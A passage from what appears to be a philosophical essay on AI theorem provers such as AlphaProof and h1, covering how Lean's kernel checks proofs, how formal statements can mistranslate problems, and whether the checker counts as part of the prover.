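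The tactics build a *proof term*, a complete record of the argument. Here the term is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. The kernel checks that the term has the form the statement requires. If the function returned the proofs in their original order, the kernel would reject the term, because it would have a proof of P where the statement requires a proof of Q. A tactic can be a long program with bugs, but those bugs can't get a bad proof accepted, because the kernel checks the term the tactic produces.

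An AI prover proposes the tactics that a user would otherwise write. The result of Lean's check on those tactics can be used to guide the current search for a proof, or to change the model's weights so that it finds proofs more easily later.

### Guiding a search and training a network

AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, uses the verdict for both. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that takes in the current goals and proposes several tactics, along with an estimate of how many steps the proof still needs. Suppose it proposes eight tactics and Lean can carry out only three. The search program discards the other five and explores the new goals that the three produced, concentrating on those that seem closest to a proof. If the network estimated four steps for a goal but every continuation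 now seems to need ten, the program revises the estimate and may try another branch. All this can happen without changing the network's weights.

To provide training material, a language model translated about 1 million mathematical problems into some 80 million Lean statements, often producing several versions of the same problem. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements. Each tactic lowered the score by one point, so a five-step proof scored −5. The network learned to predict these scores and to favour tactics that had appeared in successful proofs and disproofs.

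The training program discarded failed attempts before it updated the weights, so the network never learned directly from a failure that a tactic led nowhere. This fits awkwardly with Bickhard's view of learning as guidance by error, although the network did learn from one kind of mismatch, when a successful proof turned out longer or shorter than the network had estimated. Failures also had an indirect effect, because another program gave AlphaProof a larger search budget for statements it had recently failed to settle.

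At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof, and each solution took it two to three days. During that time AlphaProof trained on variations of the problem, so the proof checker's verdicts on those variations changed its weights to help it find a proof for the original problem.

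A newer system uses Lean's feedback only to guide the search. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) puts a simple program around an ordinary language model and leaves the model's weights fixed. The model edits a proof, and after every edit Lean returns a list of errors and remaining goals. If the model submits a proof that fails the final check, a language model summarises the attempt, and work continues from the summary. One successful run went through 1,123 summaries.

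With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of 672 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved all six problems from the 2026 Olympiad and settled eight of 236 research problems marked as open. These results are much better than those language models achieved by reviewing their own answers, and they show that a model can gain a lot from a reliable outside verdict even when the model learns nothing permanent from that verdict.

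### A faultless proof of the wrong statement

Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so subtraction stops there, and 3 − 5 is 0. It follows that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n, and the kernel will accept a proof of this. Someone who was thinking of the integers, where the answer is −1, would then have a correct proof of a statement she didn't intend.

Such a slip can make a proof worthless. Suppose a programmer wants to show that an account can never be overdrawn, and writes the balance and the withdrawal as natural numbers. Lean will accept a proof that the balance minus the withdrawal is never below zero, even for a withdrawal of £50 from a balance of £30, because its subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero. *FormalRx* (2026), which classifies the ways a formal statement can depart from the original problem, lists "Truncation Error" as a separate category.

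The coding agent with a faulty test could at least compare the test with the user's request. AlphaProof's network takes in only the formal goals, so it has nothing to compare them with. A mistranslation isn't an error by the standard AlphaProof applies. Hubert and colleagues consider even a mistranslated statement useful for training, because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove it.

Such mismatches are common. Before the 2024 Olympiad, Lean experts judged translations by AlphaProof's language model of 50 Olympiad problems and 50 Putnam problems. They accepted 60 per cent of the Olympiad translations and 64 per cent of the Putnam translations. In combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, only a third of the Olympiad translations were correct.

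People make these mistakes too, though apparently less often. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, each checked by human reviewers before it is added. A later audit of 100 statements found at least 14 that didn't match the original. Seven differed only slightly and were still at least as hard to prove, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than the original. Contributors have corrected 291 such mismatches across the collection, at least 83 per cent of which came from mistranslating originals that were accurate and explicit.

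A statement that is too weak is particularly easy to miss, because a prover is likely to prove it. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), a review of an older set of competition problems, points out that a model gets full credit for proving an oversimplified version. It also reports 16 problems that nobody could prove as written.

### Checking a statement against its meaning

Hubert and colleagues used Lean to check whether their model's formal translations of problems were equivalent to ones that experts had written. But an expert's translation may be wrong too, and comparing it with a third formal statement would raise the same problem again. This resembles Bickhard's objection to checking codes against codes, except that here people know what the original problem means and can check the translation against that.

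A prover can still help people find mismatches between a formal statement and the theorem it is meant to express. h1 produced a short disproof of a Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional shapes that Grigori Perelman had proved two decades earlier. The Lean version had left out a hypothesis. Anyone who knows of Perelman's proof can tell from the disproof that the Lean statement must be wrong, and a language model trained on mathematical writing might be able to tell too.

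*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial check in AlphaProof Nexus, a system that combines a language model with Lean and AlphaProof. A language model had translated 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers into formal statements. Before trying to prove a conjecture, the system had to prove that the formal definition produced the sequence's first few published terms. If the published sequence began 1, 2, 4 and the formal definition gave 0, 1, 2, the proof would fail. This is a coherence check like the woman's with the ruler, since the definition and the published terms come from partly separate sources. But a definition can produce the right terms while the conjecture about it is mistranslated, so people still reviewed the results and confirmed 44 as correctly translated and new.

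Sometimes the original problem is ambiguous, so a translation has no single meaning to match. Paul Erdős's problem 125, as numbered in an online catalogue, concerned the "density" of a set of numbers, which has several mathematical definitions. After AlphaProof Nexus found a proof using one of them, the wording was changed to "lower density", and the system solved that version too. No checker could have compared the first formal statement with the intended one until somebody decided which density was meant.

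### Is the kernel part of the prover?

Lean detects invalid steps, but it is less clear that AlphaProof's network does. The search program discards an invalid tactic without passing the rejection back to the network. Given the same goals again, the network will assign the same probabilities as before. In h1, by contrast, Lean's error message becomes part of the model's input.

If the system consists of the network, the search program and Lean, then it detects its own invalid steps. But by the same reasoning, a network and its training program form a larger learner that detects its own errors. Even a stopped clock and its owner form a system that can detect that the clock is wrong. Bickhard's distinction between system-detectable and observer-detectable errors would then depend on where someone chose to draw the system's boundary. A principle for drawing it should at least rule out counting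 the owner as part of the clock.

One candidate is *causal integration*, the principle that things form one system if they continually affect one another, much more than they interact with anything else. AlphaProof's network and Lean fit this description well during a search, because every tactic goes to Lean and the resulting goals come back to the network. But once the search has found a proof, a program runs the standard version of Lean on it just once, as a safeguard. By this principle, Lean would be part of the prover during the search and an outside check afterwards. That isn't absurd, since a teacher who helps a pupil with each line of a proof may later mark her exam.

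Causal integration would also include the training program in the system while the network is training, but not once the network is in use. It would exclude the clock's owner, who looks at the clock a few times a day and rarely touches it. But integration comes in degrees, and the principle doesn't specify how much is enough, so someone who wanted to exclude Lean could require a little more integration.

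In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) proposed a different test, now known as the *parity principle*. If something outside a person's head does a job that we would readily count as part of her thinking if it were done inside her head, it is part of her thinking. Their best-known example is Otto, who has memory loss and relies on a notebook the way other people rely on memory. They argue that a museum's address in his notebook can be part of what he believes, even before he looks it up.

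Suppose engineers trained a network to do the kernel's checking in its own layers. Most people would then say that the network checked its own steps, so by parity it shouldn't matter that a separate program does the checking. The training program would also count as part of the system, if we would say that a network that computed its own loss had detected its own error. The clock's owner is also hard to exclude, since a clock with a part that did what she does would be self-correcting.

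*There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* objects that there is also an internalist parity principle, and that choosing between it and Clark and Chalmers's principle would mean assuming an answer in advance. The prover raises a similar difficulty. The kernel seems to be part of the prover if we compare it with a checker inside the network, but something the prover consults if we compare it with a colleague to whom a mathematician sends each line of her proof. Clark and Chalmers could also apply their principle to an existing mind, since Otto plainly had beliefs before he had a notebook, whereas it is disputed whether the prover has anything like a mind to extend.

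The third principle, *self-maintaining organisation*, counts things as one system if they help keep one another in existence, as a woman's eyes and the rest of her body do. A pacemaker might qualify if its owner keeps having the battery replaced. But Lean doesn't keep AlphaProof's network in existence, and the network does nothing to preserve Lean. A training program changes a network's weights without preserving the network, and a clock does little to keep its owner alive. This principle therefore excludes the kernel, the training program and the clock's owner. It also implies that the network alone isn't a self-maintaining system, so the kernel isn't outside such a system.

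### Does any principle avoid being chosen to suit the verdict?

As a criterion for where the system ends, self-maintaining organisation leaves the least room for adjustment. Bickhard adopted it to explain the functions of hearts and other organs, not to exclude theorem provers, and it gives the right answer for the clock. But it settles the prover's case only for those who already accept the self-maintenance reading of his condition. On the functional reading, the relevant fact is that the search changes direction when Lean rejects a tactic, and Lean need not also keep the network running.

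Someone who prefers the functional reading could define causal integration more precisely by looking for the smallest group of parts that anticipates an outcome, registers a mismatch and is guided by it. For the clock, that group is just the owner, who can expect the right time and notice a wrong one without relying on the clock. For AlphaProof, it includes the network, the search program and Lean. The network estimates how long a proof will be but can't check whether a tactic is valid. Lean does that check but doesn't propose tactics. For a classifier in training, the group includes the training program and the labels, but there is no such group once the classifier is in use.

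This version seems fair, because it comes from the first three of the four questions and not from anything special about provers. But under the principle, any collection of parts that detects errors counts as a system that detects its own errors, even if one of the parts is a person. We can then use the functional reading to identify which collection detects an error, but it gives us little reason to say that the error belongs to the AI model in particular.

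None of these ways of including Lean would have caught a mismatch between the problem AlphaProof Nexus solved and the one the mathematician Ben Green intended. The problem, from Green's list of open questions, is whether two collections of functions are the same. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the system produced a valid proof for functions whose values are real numbers. Green then told them that he had meant complex numbers, which include the square roots of negative numbers. The researchers used numerical calculations to find a possible counterexample to the version he had intended and wrote it in Lean, and the system proved that it was a counterexample.
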